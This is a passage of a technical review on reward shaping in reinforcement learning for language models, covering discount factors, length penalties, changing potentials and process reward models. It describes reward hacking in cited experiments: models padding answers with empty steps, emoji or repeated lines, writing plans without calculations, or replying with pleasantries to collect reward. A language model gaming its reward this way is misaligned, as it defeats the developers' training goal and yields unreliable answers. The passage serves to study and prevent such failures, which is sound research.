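Responses became 13% to 22% shorter, with almost no change in accuracy. For two larger models tested on harder problems, responses became 14% to 43% shorter. Their accuracy rose by about 10 points on AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems, and fell by about 1 point or less on the Olympiad set.

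These experiments are good evidence that ordinary training leaves removable text in responses, but weaker evidence that discounting is safe in general. For each model and dataset, Ayoub and colleagues reported the discounted run with the shortest responses among those whose training accuracy at least matched the undiscounted run's, so the results exclude settings that visibly hurt training accuracy. The responses were also short, averaging under 1,300 tokens. In a separate sweep with Qwen3 1.7B on GSM8K, lowering $\gamma$ kept shortening the responses but eventually reduced accuracy, as the theory predicts.

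### Separate discount factors for separate rewards

Discounting was much more harmful in experiments with longer responses. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write up to about 14,000 tokens per response. One reward came at the end of the response and depended on correctness and length. The other subtracted 0.05 for every token in a 40-token sequence that had already appeared in the response.

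They suspected that these rewards needed different discount factors. A penalty for repetition should fall on the tokens that repeat, while a correct answer may depend on a step thousands of tokens earlier. So they gave each reward $m$ its own factor $\gamma_m$ when computing the advantage of the token at position $t$:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0}\sum_m \gamma_m^{\,l}\, r_{m,\,t+l} - V(s_t)$$

Here $r_{m,\,t+l}$ is the amount of reward $m$ that arrives $l$ tokens after position $t$, and $V(s_t)$ is the baseline at position $t$. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and its first row shows the model before reinforcement learning.

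| γ for correctness | γ for repetition | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 53.5 | 2.1 | 19.5 | 30.7 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 55.2 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 32.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 25.5 |

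Lowering the correctness discount factor to 0.999 made the model score below its starting point on three of the four tests, and lowering it to 0.99 did so on all four. The repetition discount factors gave such similar results that the best setting is uncertain, but discounting correctness consistently hurt scores by a large amount.

With a discount factor of 0.99, the model used the word "alternatively" more often and dropped approaches that did not lead quickly to an answer. Yeo and colleagues call this short-term thinking. They suggest that only the tokens shortly before the correct answer received much reward, so earlier steps toward it were undervalued. The arithmetic supports this explanation, since a token 500 places before the end gets less than 1% of the final reward.

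The way the discount is applied in training, besides length, may explain some of the contrast with Ayoub and colleagues. They multiply the correctness reward by $\gamma^K$ once and give the result to the whole response, so an early token gets as much credit as a late one. In the formula above, credit also shrinks with distance from the answer. No experiment has varied these two factors separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

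Using separate discount factors for the two rewards can also avoid mismatched shaping. A developer can leave the correctness reward undiscounted and discount the shaping reward by a factor of 0.99, provided that the shaping formula also uses 0.99. The potentials of later states then cancel, so the discounted shaping rewards from position $t$ onward sum to $-\Phi(s_t)$, which does not depend on the next token.

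Yeo and colleagues designed the end-of-response reward in these experiments to penalize long wrong answers less than short ones, so that the model would think longer when it was unlikely to be right. A wrong answer scored −10 at zero length and about 0 near the limit, while a correct answer scored between 1 and 2, with shorter ones scoring higher. After enough training, the model instead lengthened its answers to hard questions by repeating itself, so they needed the repetition penalty. A reward of −1 for failure combined with a discount creates the same kind of incentive, usually unintentionally.

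Discounting by turn avoids the problem of very long horizons. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model that could answer a mathematics problem again after each mistake. They compared a constant reward for eventual success with one that fell by 0.2 per turn and one that halved with each turn. All three gave similar success rates, but halving reduced the number of attempts by roughly 10%. A discount factor of 0.5 would be far too steep if applied per token, but it is workable when an episode has at most a handful of turns. Discounting by turn does not penalize length within a turn, so a model can use fewer turns by thinking longer before it answers.

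### Discounting compared with a penalty per token

Ayoub and colleagues describe a small negative reward per step as equivalent to discounting and expect their results to carry over. This is right for successful responses, but the per-step penalty also lowers the return of failed responses, while discounting does not. Near $\gamma = 1$, discounting lowers the expected return by about $(1-\gamma)\,p\,(L-1)$, which counts only successful responses. A penalty of $c$ per token lowers it by $c$ times the average length of all responses.

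Suppose two strategies both succeed half the time. One always takes 10 steps. The other takes 8 steps when it succeeds and 100 when it fails. Discounting favours the second strategy and a fixed penalty favours the first.

Wrong responses can account for most of the text a model generates. Fatemi and colleagues measured a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on the AIME 2024 competition. Its correct responses averaged 7,462 tokens and its wrong ones 14,269. The wrong ones were also more numerous, so they made up about four-fifths of the total. A developer who wants to reduce cost would want to shorten them too, but discounting gives no direct incentive to do so if failure earns zero. Concise reasoning learned from correct responses may still carry over to wrong ones.

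A large enough penalty makes giving up worthwhile, as in the running example, and Fatemi and colleagues warn that a penalty that suits short problems may be wrong for long ones. Discounting outcome rewards of 1 and 0 never makes the return negative, so stopping without an answer cannot beat an attempt that has some chance of success.

Both discounting and a per-token penalty can still favor guessing. On a four-option multiple-choice question, a 10,000-token solution might be right 90% of the time and an immediate one-token guess 25% of the time. Guessing then has the higher return if $\gamma$ is below about 0.99987, or if the penalty is above about 0.000065 per token.

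Discounting also adapts to difficulty, unlike a fixed per-token penalty. Suppose a stretch of reasoning raises the chance of success by 2 percentage points. At $\gamma = 0.9999$, it is worth up to about 1,800 tokens if the chance rises from 10% to 12%, but only about 220 tokens if it rises from 90% to 92%, because the token limit under discounting depends on the relative gain. With a penalty of 0.00001 per token, the limit is 2,000 tokens in both cases.

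Some length penalties share this behaviour. ALP multiplies its per-token penalty by the model's current success rate on the prompt, which resembles the factor $p$ in the expansion, but it also penalizes wrong answers. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) applies its length term only to correct responses. The term rewards those shorter than the average correct response to the same prompt and penalizes those that are longer.

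The main objection to discounting is the loss of distant rewards. Fatemi and colleagues note that if a problem needs more reasoning than the discount allows for, the model may never learn that the correct answer is worth reaching. They recommend adjusting $\lambda$, a parameter of the advantage estimate, instead. A penalty keeps the full value of a correct answer and subtracts an explicit amount, which is easier to check against the actual price of a token.

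A mild discount on correctness is a reasonable choice for tasks with a binary grader and responses of a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. A small explicit penalty is easier to control when responses are very long or failures consume most of the budget. Yang and colleagues note that more study is still needed on how discounting and length penalties interact and whether combining them has any practical advantage.

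### Whether the objective should favour brevity

The simplest argument for brevity is that longer responses take more time, computation and memory. There is also evidence that they can be less accurate. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three small models with several length-control methods at different strengths. In many comparisons, accuracy peaked at an intermediate length. On AIME 2024, the best penalised version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the version without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000.

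Responses can also keep getting longer during training when the objective ignores length. Yeo and colleagues rewarded only correctness, so their objective was length-neutral apart from the context limit. Responses still grew until they reached that limit, and accuracy fell because many never finished.

The average lengths in Fatemi and colleagues' data are weaker evidence. Correct responses were shorter than wrong ones, but hard problems tend to produce both long responses and mistakes, so the averages cannot show that shortening a given response would make it more accurate.

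The case against starts from another measurement by Nohara and colleagues, who sampled many responses to each problem and checked whether the most frequent answer was correct. It was correct more often as length increased, even where the accuracy of individual responses levelled off or fell. Longer reasoning led the models to favour the right answer on more problems, but it also led more of the individual responses to other answers. A user who reads one response would do best with an intermediate length, while a user who takes a majority vote over many would do better with longer ones, so no single discount factor suits both.

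The position of the peak may also depend on the training budget. Each comparison trained all versions of a model for the same number of steps, so a version that writes long responses might have improved with more steps. On Qwen3-1.7B, the version without a penalty matched or slightly exceeded the best penalised version.

Factors other than discounting can also shorten responses. Fatemi and colleagues continued training the 1.5B model on just eight problems with no length term in the reward, and its average response length over four tests fell from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens. Average accuracy rose slightly, from 57.0% to 58.4%, though it fell by about 3 points on MATH-500. They attribute the shorter responses to the training algorithm. Yang and colleagues describe another option: state a token budget in the prompt and reward the model for keeping to it, so that the user can choose the length after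 training.

Ayoub and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning may belong to an earlier stage, for discovering strategies, and shorter reasoning to a later one, for compressing them. A developer could follow this order by training at $\gamma = 1$ until accuracy stops rising and then lowering the discount factor. Any potential-based shaping would have to switch to the new factor at the same time.

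## Potentials that are learned or change during training

So far the potential has been a fixed function. In language-model training it is usually an estimate, for example of the chance that the current model will turn a partial response into a correct answer. That chance changes as the model learns, so a useful estimate has to change too. The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell doesn't cover this case, because their proof uses the same Φ throughout.

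### Subtract the value recorded on arrival

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the theorem to potentials that change over time. Let $\Phi_t(s)$ be the potential of state $s$ at time $t$. An agent that arrives in $s$ at time $t$ and in $s'$ at time $t+1$ receives

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi_{t+1}(s') - \Phi_t(s)$$

Both values date from the moment of arrival. Whatever number the agent was credited with on entering a state, it loses the same number on leaving, even if the estimate has changed in the meantime. The intermediate terms then cancel as before:

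$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - \Phi_t(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi_T(s_T) - \Phi_0(s_0)$$

With a final potential of zero, the total is $-\Phi_0(s_0)$, which is settled before the agent does anything.

Suppose there is no discounting and the prompt has a potential of 0.5. The model can stop immediately, or write one more step and then stop. The extra step leads to a prefix with a potential of 0.6, but an update raises that potential to 0.8 before the response ends.

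| Response | First shaping reward | Second shaping reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | −0.5 | | −0.5 |
| Extra step, subtracting the recorded 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Extra step, subtracting the recomputed 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.8 | −0.7 |

Recomputing the potential costs the longer response 0.2, which has nothing to do with its quality.

*Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general formula for this error. In its set-up, a language model repeatedly revises the weights of a potential, and each step uses the current version for both of its states. Every intermediate state then leaves behind

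$$\gamma^{t+1}\big[\Phi_t(s_{t+1}) - \Phi_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\big]$$

If estimates tend to rise during training, this is a penalty for each extra step, and if they tend to fall, it is a bonus. In the running example, a drift of 0.02 between consecutive steps is enough to change the best strategy either way (leaving out the prompt's potential, which is the same for all three):

| Strategy | Steps | Consistent potentials | Estimates rise by 0.02 per step | Estimates fall by 0.02 per step |
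|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| B | 10 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| C | 30, mostly padding | 0.70 | 0.12 | 1.28 |

A developer can avoid the problem by waiting until a response is finished and then scoring all its prefixes with one frozen version of the potential. The potential can then change freely between batches.

When training compares several responses to the same prompt, a changing potential can still make reward depend on length. Long responses finish later, so they may be scored with a newer version of the potential. If that version puts the prompt's potential 0.05 higher, the long responses lose 0.05 relative to the short ones. Using one version for the whole group prevents this, as does recording the prompt's potential before any response begins.

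### Potentials that never settle

Before 2012, some researchers believed that an agent's policy could not converge until its potential had converged. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. The agent received a reward of -1 for each step and 100 for reaching the goal. Each time the agent entered a state, that state received a new random potential between 0 and 50. In another version, the random potentials tended to be higher in states further from the goal, which encouraged the agent to move away from the goal.

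Over 100 repetitions, agents in both versions learned the 41-step route, though they took longer than agents without shaping. The potentials contained no useful information and never stopped changing, but the agent always lost the value it had gained, so the best route stayed the same.

Devlin and Kudenko also tried random potentials in a small game where two agents have to coordinate. Without shaping, the agents learned the best joint strategy less than 10% of the time. With random shaping they learned it more often, apparently because the extra exploration led them to a different equilibrium. They never settled on a combination that was not an equilibrium of the original game. Shaping can therefore preserve a game's equilibria and still change which one the agents learn.

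### Potentials that depend on the action

Advice often concerns actions rather than states: "turn right here" rather than "this is a good place to be". In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended shaping to potentials of the form $\Phi(s,a)$:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$$

where $a'$ is the action the agent takes next. The intermediate terms still cancel, but the term left at the start is now $-\Phi(s,a)$, and the agent chooses $a$. The optimal values become

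$$Q'^{*}(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s,a)$$

Shaping subtracts the potential $\Phi(s,a)$ from each action's value, and this amount differs between actions in the same state, so the action with the highest shaped value may not be the best one. The agent has to add the potential back and pick the action that maximises $Q'^{*}(s,a) + \Phi(s,a)$.

*Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) shows how potential-based advice can confuse the person giving it. Suppose an expert wants to encourage one action, so they give it a potential of 1 and leave everything else at zero. Without discounting, taking that action earns an immediate shaping reward of $0 - 1 = -1$, which discourages it.

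A simpler option for text is to assign the potential to the next prefix, which the current prefix and the next token together determine. Ordinary state-based shaping then applies, with the potential set to zero for finished responses, and token sampling needs no correction.

### An attempt to convert any reward

Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted an expert to be able to specify any bonus $R^\dagger(s,a)$ directly, while a learned potential preserved the optimal policy. Their method trains a second value function, $\Phi$, on the negative of the bonus. Once it has converged, it satisfies

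$$\Phi(s,a) = -R^\dagger(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(s',a')\big]$$

and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)\big] = R^\dagger(s,a)$$

On average, the shaping reward equals the bonus the expert asked for. Because the potential changes during training, Harutyunyan and colleagues used the time-dependent form. They concluded that the leftover term was the negative of the initial potential, $-\Phi_0(s,a)$. The agent would then need no correction if $\Phi$ started at zero.

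One test of the method used a 20-by-20 grid, with a bonus for every move right or down, towards the goal. An agent that received this bonus directly got worse over time because it found a loop that let it collect the bonus repeatedly. An agent that received the converted bonus learned faster than one with no bonus.

However, *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), which Harutyunyan co-wrote, showed that the guarantee was wrong. The term $-\Phi_0(s,a)$ is correct only for the first action. For an action chosen at a later time $t$, the term is $-\Phi_t(s,a)$, which is no longer zero and differs between actions.

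A less technical argument also shows that something had to be wrong. If the converted reward matches the bonus on average, an agent that applies no correction is maximising the original reward plus the bonus, so the conversion preserves the bonus's incentives.

Behboudian and colleagues demonstrated the failure on a four-square grid. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, and a deliberately bad expert gave a bonus of 1 for each move away from it. The converted bonus kept the agent from learning the shortest route, even with more exploration. Adding the current $\Phi_t(s,a)$ back when choosing actions restored the optimal policy, but even with good advice, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one without advice. Good advice makes $\Phi$ increasingly negative. The agent therefore adds back a value more negative than the earlier ones that shaped its rewards, which discourages the recommended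 actions.

Their alternative, *policy-invariant explicit shaping* (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns $Q$ from the original reward and $\Phi$ from the advice, then picks the action that maximises

$$Q(s,a) - \xi\,\Phi(s,a)$$

The weight $\xi$ starts at 1 and falls steadily to zero. PIES found the best route despite bad advice, and good advice sped up its learning on both the large grid and in balancing a pole on a cart. But the fading schedule needs tuning. In the four-square grid, the best schedules removed bad advice after 5 episodes and good advice after 50, and a developer may not know in advance whether the advice is good.

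A developer could fade out a dense reward for a language model in the same way, but length effects would persist until late in the schedule. If the bonus starts at 0.02 per step, C stays ahead of B until the bonus halves, and a harmlessly padded copy of B stays ahead of the original until the bonus reaches zero. Even then, an undiscounted outcome reward gives the model no incentive to drop padding it has already learned.

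### Exploration bonuses that depend on history

Many agents receive a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The bonus depends on what the agent has already seen, and it can distract the agent from its task. In the well-known "noisy TV" problem, an agent stays in front of a screen of random images because it can never predict the next one.

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, allow the potential to depend on anything, including the agent's whole training history. For an episode that ends at time $N$, they prove that the optimal policies stay the same if the expected value of

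$$\gamma^{N-t}\Phi_N - \Phi_t$$

does not depend on the action at time $t$, for every $t$. A final potential of zero is one way to achieve this. Another is to let both terms depend on the action in ways that cancel.

*Potential-based intrinsic motivation* (PBIM) gives the agent its intrinsic-motivation bonuses as usual, then subtracts their accumulated total at the last step, adjusted for discounting. A variant also subtracts an estimate of the average bonus at each earlier step. PBIM requires episodes that end and bonuses that don't depend on the agent's later actions. In two small grid worlds, it kept the agent from settling on a worse policy and sometimes sped up training.

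The rule that a potential can't depend on later actions matters when a grader reads a whole response before scoring its steps. If a late token makes an early step look better, the early step's bonus and the final subtraction both rise, leaving the response's total unchanged. But an algorithm that credits each token only with the rewards after it will count the larger subtraction against the late token.

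Generalized reward matching subtracts each bonus by the end of the episode, and can do so after a fixed delay of $D$ steps. PBIM is the special case where $D$ is at least the length of the episode. If $D$ is zero, the method cancels each bonus immediately. A shorter delay avoids one large subtraction at the end, but the agent keeps each bonus for less time.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* drops the requirement that bonus totals be independent of the agent's actions. Its method, ADOPS, estimates the expected future task reward and the expected future bonus separately. If an action is worse for the task than the best one, ADOPS caps its bonus just below the level at which it would become the best choice. If an action is among the best for the task, ADOPS raises its bonus if needed to keep it from being at a disadvantage. For example, if the best action has a task value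 of 0.9 and no bonus, an action with a task value of 0.7 could keep a bonus of just under 0.2, ignoring future bonuses. The method doesn't require episodes to end, and it allows bonuses that depend on later actions.

In the Montezuma's Revenge experiments, the baseline agent received an uncorrected bonus for states that a second network predicts poorly. Bahrpeyma's survey describes this agent as exploring without shaping. ADOPS beat the baseline, but PBIM, reward matching and PIES did not. Montezuma's Revenge is a hard test, but these results come from only one game.

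For language models, ADOPS is weakest when two responses are equally good. It has to treat B and a harmlessly padded copy of B as equal, but small errors in the value estimates could make either one look worse and cap that response's bonus. GRPO compares whole responses and doesn't produce these estimates.

### Why recent papers seem to disagree

Müller and Kudenko (2026) write in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* that the guarantee "still holds" when the potential changes. Zhang and colleagues write that the standard guarantee "no longer applies directly" if they update their length model along with the policy, and they prefer to keep the model fixed. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports that changing the potential violates the guarantee.

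These statements are compatible because they concern different procedures:

- Zhang and colleagues refer to the 1999 theorem, which assumes a fixed potential. Updating the potential takes their method outside that theorem, but Devlin and Kudenko's version would cover it if each step subtracted the recorded value.
- The multi-agent paper changes the potential while using the same version for both states of a step. Its cancellation fails whenever a change falls within an episode. Changes between episodes would leave no remainder.
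- Müller and Kudenko cite the 2012 theorem but do something slightly different. After each update, they recompute every stored shaping reward with the new potential. Each step then uses a single version, so until the next update the agent faces ordinary shaping with a fixed potential.

Bahrpeyma makes the same distinction between recomputing both values in a stored step, which gives a series of fixed-potential problems, and recomputing only one, which breaks the cancellation. The survey adds that if a potential depends on the learner's parameters, the 2012 theorem applies to a larger process whose state includes those parameters, but not automatically to the original task. Freezing the potential while scoring a response avoids this problem because the potential then depends only on the text.

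As with a fixed potential, the guarantee does not cover the speed of learning. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily. A changing potential also makes training harder for algorithms that learn a value function. If the potential of a prefix rises from 0.6 to 0.7, the reward for reaching it immediately rises by 0.1, but the value function still predicts the old, higher return from that prefix. Until the value function adjusts, the token that led to the prefix looks 0.1 better than it is. Storing the original potentials doesn't solve this, because a training batch may mix steps from many versions of the potential. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study of which way of handling stored steps works best.

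### Wrong potentials and inconsistent potentials

Müller and Kudenko's experiments show that agents can still learn the original task when the potential contains large errors. They asked a small vision-language model which of two images showed a simulated robot closer to its goal, and fitted a potential to the answers. On two tasks the answers were no better than chance, yet the agents did slightly better than agents without shaping. When the researchers replaced the model with a labeller that was always wrong, agents learned more slowly at first but still learned to maximise the original reward. Using the fitted scores directly as an added reward led to worse policies on three of the five tasks in the main comparison, although the model's answers on those tasks were right 59% to 70% of the time.

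An inconsistent potential can harm training even if each score is reasonable. Suppose a grader gives a prefix 0.60 when it ends with the newest step, but 0.55 once another step follows it. The shaping reward adds 0.60 and then subtracts only 0.55, which leaves a bonus of 0.05 for every extra step. If the two scores differ only by random noise, the difference averages to zero and the noise only makes learning harder. Scoring each prefix once and reusing that score prevents both problems.

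Asking a grader to compare the text before and after each step is riskier, because its answers may not correspond to any potential. In Müller and Kudenko's tests on one set of tasks, the vision-language model preferred the second image at least 80% of the time, even though each pair appeared in both orders. A grader with that bias would reward most steps, including padding, if it always saw the longer text second. Müller and Kudenko avoided this by drawing the pairs in random order and fitting one score to each image, so the bias made the potential less accurate but could not give the agent extra reward for taking more steps.

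## Adding up scores from process reward models

A process reward model reads a partial solution and scores its newest step, usually from 0 to 1 according to how likely the step is to be correct. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, conclude that these models are often better at choosing among finished solutions than models that score only the whole response. They find the advantage less clear in reinforcement learning, where a policy can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

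The simplest way to train on these scores is to add them to the outcome reward. If a correct answer earns $w$ and a strategy's steps have an average score of $\bar{s}$, its expected return is

$$wp + \bar{s}\,T$$

The average score plays the same role as the constant bonus $c$ in earlier sections. Adding a term to the reward is safe for every base reward only if the term's total is the same for every complete response. Summed step scores don't meet this condition, because each acceptable step raises the total.

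These scores act as very large per-step bonuses. In the running example, C overtakes B once the bonus exceeds 0.01 per step. Scores of 0.9 per step give totals of 4.4 for A, 9.9 for B and 27.7 for C. Making a correct answer worth 5 instead of 1 only raises the threshold to 0.05.

A more accurate scorer would not help. A line that restates an earlier result is a correct step, so even a perfect correctness scorer would give it a 1.

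### Near-empty steps and a return of 146

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses a separate value model to estimate each token's advantage. A correct answer earned a reward of 5, and each step also earned its score from a process reward model.

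The scorer's training labels came from having a larger model finish each partial solution eight times. The last step in the partial solution was labelled correct if any of the eight attempts reached the right answer. A redundant step usually passes this test because it leaves the problem as solvable as before.

The table shows the percentage accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, both when the model always picks the most probable token and when it samples. Clip and Delta are two fixes that Gao and colleagues proposed.

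| Training reward | Most probable token | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Outcome only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Outcome plus step scores, after one of five epochs | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Outcome plus Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Outcome plus Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Outcome plus Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

After one training pass through the data with summed scores, the model was less accurate than before, and its responses were longer in both tokens and steps. One response, to a question about the tenth term of a sequence, opened with steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.93 to 0.98. Later steps were just an emoji or a single word such as "ready" or "nothing", and scored 0.12 to 0.20. The response had a return of 146.42.

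The scorer gave the empty steps lower scores, but not zero, so 25 to 42 of them add as much to the total as a correct answer.

Gao and colleagues confirmed the cause by padding a correct solution with nonsense steps at the end, repeats of a middle step, or repeats of the final sentence. The first two kinds of padding raised the summed score steeply, even with a length penalty. Repeating the final sentence often enough raised the return both when they averaged the scores and when they applied the penalty.

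Standardising the scores only delayed the damage, with accuracy at 29.66% after two epochs and 12.36% after five. Subtracting the average score still leaves above-average steps with a positive reward, and a model can repeat those steps to collect more reward.

### Plans without solutions

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found a similar collapse with a scorer that could also give negative scores. They trained the scorer on PRM800K, a dataset of human judgements of individual reasoning steps, and used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the average over five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. Adding an outcome reward for a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

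The model had learned to write plans without solving the problems. For one trigonometry problem, it wrote seven steps with headings, such as converting cotangents to tangents and combining the results, but never calculated a value. A general statement of intent is hard to get wrong, so it tends to score well, while a calculation risks a negative score. Even when negative scores are allowed, the model therefore still gains reward by adding safe steps, and it has a further reason to avoid difficult ones.

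### Clipping turns the bonus into a charge

Clip, the first repair by Gao and colleagues, subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score $s_k$ and replaces any positive result with zero:

$$r_k = \min(s_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

With clipping, no step can receive a positive reward. Inserting a redundant step that scores above $\eta$ leaves the total unchanged, and inserting one that scores lower reduces it. In the padding tests, the clipped return fell as repetition increased.

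But the totals still differ between responses, because every step that scores below the threshold lowers the total. Suppose the threshold $\eta$ is 0.9 and the steps of a sound solution score 0.88. Each step then gets a penalty of 0.02, the same penalty that put A ahead of B in the running example. If a correct answer adds 5 to the total, A overtakes B only when the average penalty exceeds about 0.083 per step.

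This penalty will probably be largest on hard problems, where a scorer's confidence in good steps is lowest and solutions are most likely to need many steps. A response that stops after one safe step avoids the penalty, so the outcome reward has to be large enough to make a real attempt worthwhile.

### What is left after Delta cancels

Delta, the second repair, replaces most scores with the difference between neighbouring ones. For a response of $K$ steps,

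$$r_k = \begin{cases} s_k - s_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1\\ s_{K-1} & \text{if } k = K-1\\ 0 & \text{if } k = K\end{cases}$$

Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7:

| Step | Score | Delta reward | Sum of Delta rewards from this step on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 0.9, the score of the first step. The intermediate scores cancel and the last step's score isn't included, so repeating a middle step changes individual rewards but not the total.

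Delta is one step off from potential-based shaping, because the potential of a prefix would have to be the negative of the next step's score. The prompt's potential would then depend on the first step, which the model chooses. The total therefore favours a high-scoring first step. It also favours two steps over one, because a one-step response gets zero. Neither effect exceeds 1, which is a fifth of the reward for a correct answer in these experiments, and neither grows with length.

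The last column of the table shows a subtler problem. PPO credits a step only with the rewards that follow it, and for Delta these add up to the step's own score. Suppose the model could finish now, but instead writes one more acceptable step that scores 0.9 and then finishes. If the answer is equally likely to be correct either way, the extra step gets 0.9 more credit than finishing immediately would have.

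In the total, a lower reward for the previous step offsets that 0.9. Leaving out earlier rewards is normally harmless because the current action cannot change them, but under Delta the current action can change the previous step's reward. There is therefore still some incentive to continue at each possible stopping point. Training with Delta was still stable, presumably because it credits each step with at most 1, whereas plain summation also credits an early step with the scores of every later step.

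Applying Clip before Delta removes this incentive, because every score is then zero or negative. The combination had the best accuracy when the model always chose the most probable token, although Clip alone did slightly better with sampling. The three repairs differ by about one percentage point or less, which is too little to confirm the explanation.

### The minimum of the step scores

When developers use a process reward model to choose among finished solutions, they commonly judge each solution by its worst step. PURE, a method from Cheng and colleagues, applies this rule during training. It credits every step up to the worst one with the worst step's score and gives later steps no credit.

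The table shows average accuracy in per cent over the five benchmarks, for the best checkpoint of each run.

| Training reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Outcome only | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| Minimum step score only | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| Minimum step score, plus outcome for a tenth of the problems | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

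Using the minimum clearly prevented the early collapse. The evidence that it beats outcome rewards is weaker. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the combined reward scored 5 points higher than the outcome reward, but 4.5 of those points came from the small AMC 2023 set. The gain for Qwen2.5-7B was smaller but appeared on four of the five benchmarks.

Adding a step can lower the minimum score but never raise it, so the rule mildly favours fewer steps. If scores were drawn uniformly at random between 0.8 and 1, the expected minimum would be 0.84 for 4 steps, 0.82 for 10 and 0.81 for 30. B would still rank first in the running example, because the accuracy gap between A and B is larger than the gap in their minimums.

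In practice, PURE uses a soft minimum, a weighted sum in which low scores count for more:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/\tau}}\; r_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of step $i$. The sum of the $r_i^{*}$ is a soft minimum, which approaches the true minimum as $\tau$ approaches zero. Cheng and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.1, and at that setting padding a solution with high-scoring steps can raise the soft minimum without improving the worst step. For example, a solution with one step at 0.5 and nine at 0.9 has a soft minimum of 0.56. Adding twenty more steps at 0.9 raises it to 0.64, and adding a hundred instead raises it to 0.77, while the true minimum stays at 0.5.

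### How a per-step baseline produced one-step responses

PURE also produced failures in the opposite direction. In one version, Cheng and colleagues computed the average process reward per step in the other responses to the prompt and subtracted it from every step's reward.

Suppose each response's process rewards add up to 0.6 and this baseline is 0.1. Subtracting the baseline at every step leaves a one-step response with 0.5 and a ten-step response with −0.4. The model eventually wrote each response as one extremely long step, avoiding the blank lines that separated steps. Rahman and colleagues saw the same outcome when they divided each step's reward by the number of steps. A negative baseline would have favoured more steps.

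Cheng and colleagues fixed this with a baseline for each token that divides by the maximum response length, which is the same for every response. But when they trained on process scores alone, the model began at about training step 270 to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing. They attribute this to the scorer processing text from left to right, so its score for a pleasantry cannot reflect the missing solution that should follow. Scoring a response by its lowest-scoring step also favors these replies, because a single high-scoring pleasantry scores better than a long solution with one doubtful step. Adding outcome rewards for a tenth of the problems prevented this failure.

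Doubling the weight of the process scores caused another collapse, at step 365. Some long, highly repetitive responses ended in a correct answer by chance, and within five updates the model had learned to repeat itself. A true minimum neither rewards nor discourages harmless repetition. The soft minimum may have made the problem worse, because repetition dilutes the worst step's influence.

### Averages and products

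Averaging keeps the total bounded, but high scores on easy steps can still offset low scores on bad ones. *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026) compares averaging the step scores with taking their minimum on medical exam questions, with everything else the same. With averaging, the process reward rose to nearly 1 while accuracy fell below that of the untrained model, whereas taking the minimum improved accuracy and kept it above that level.

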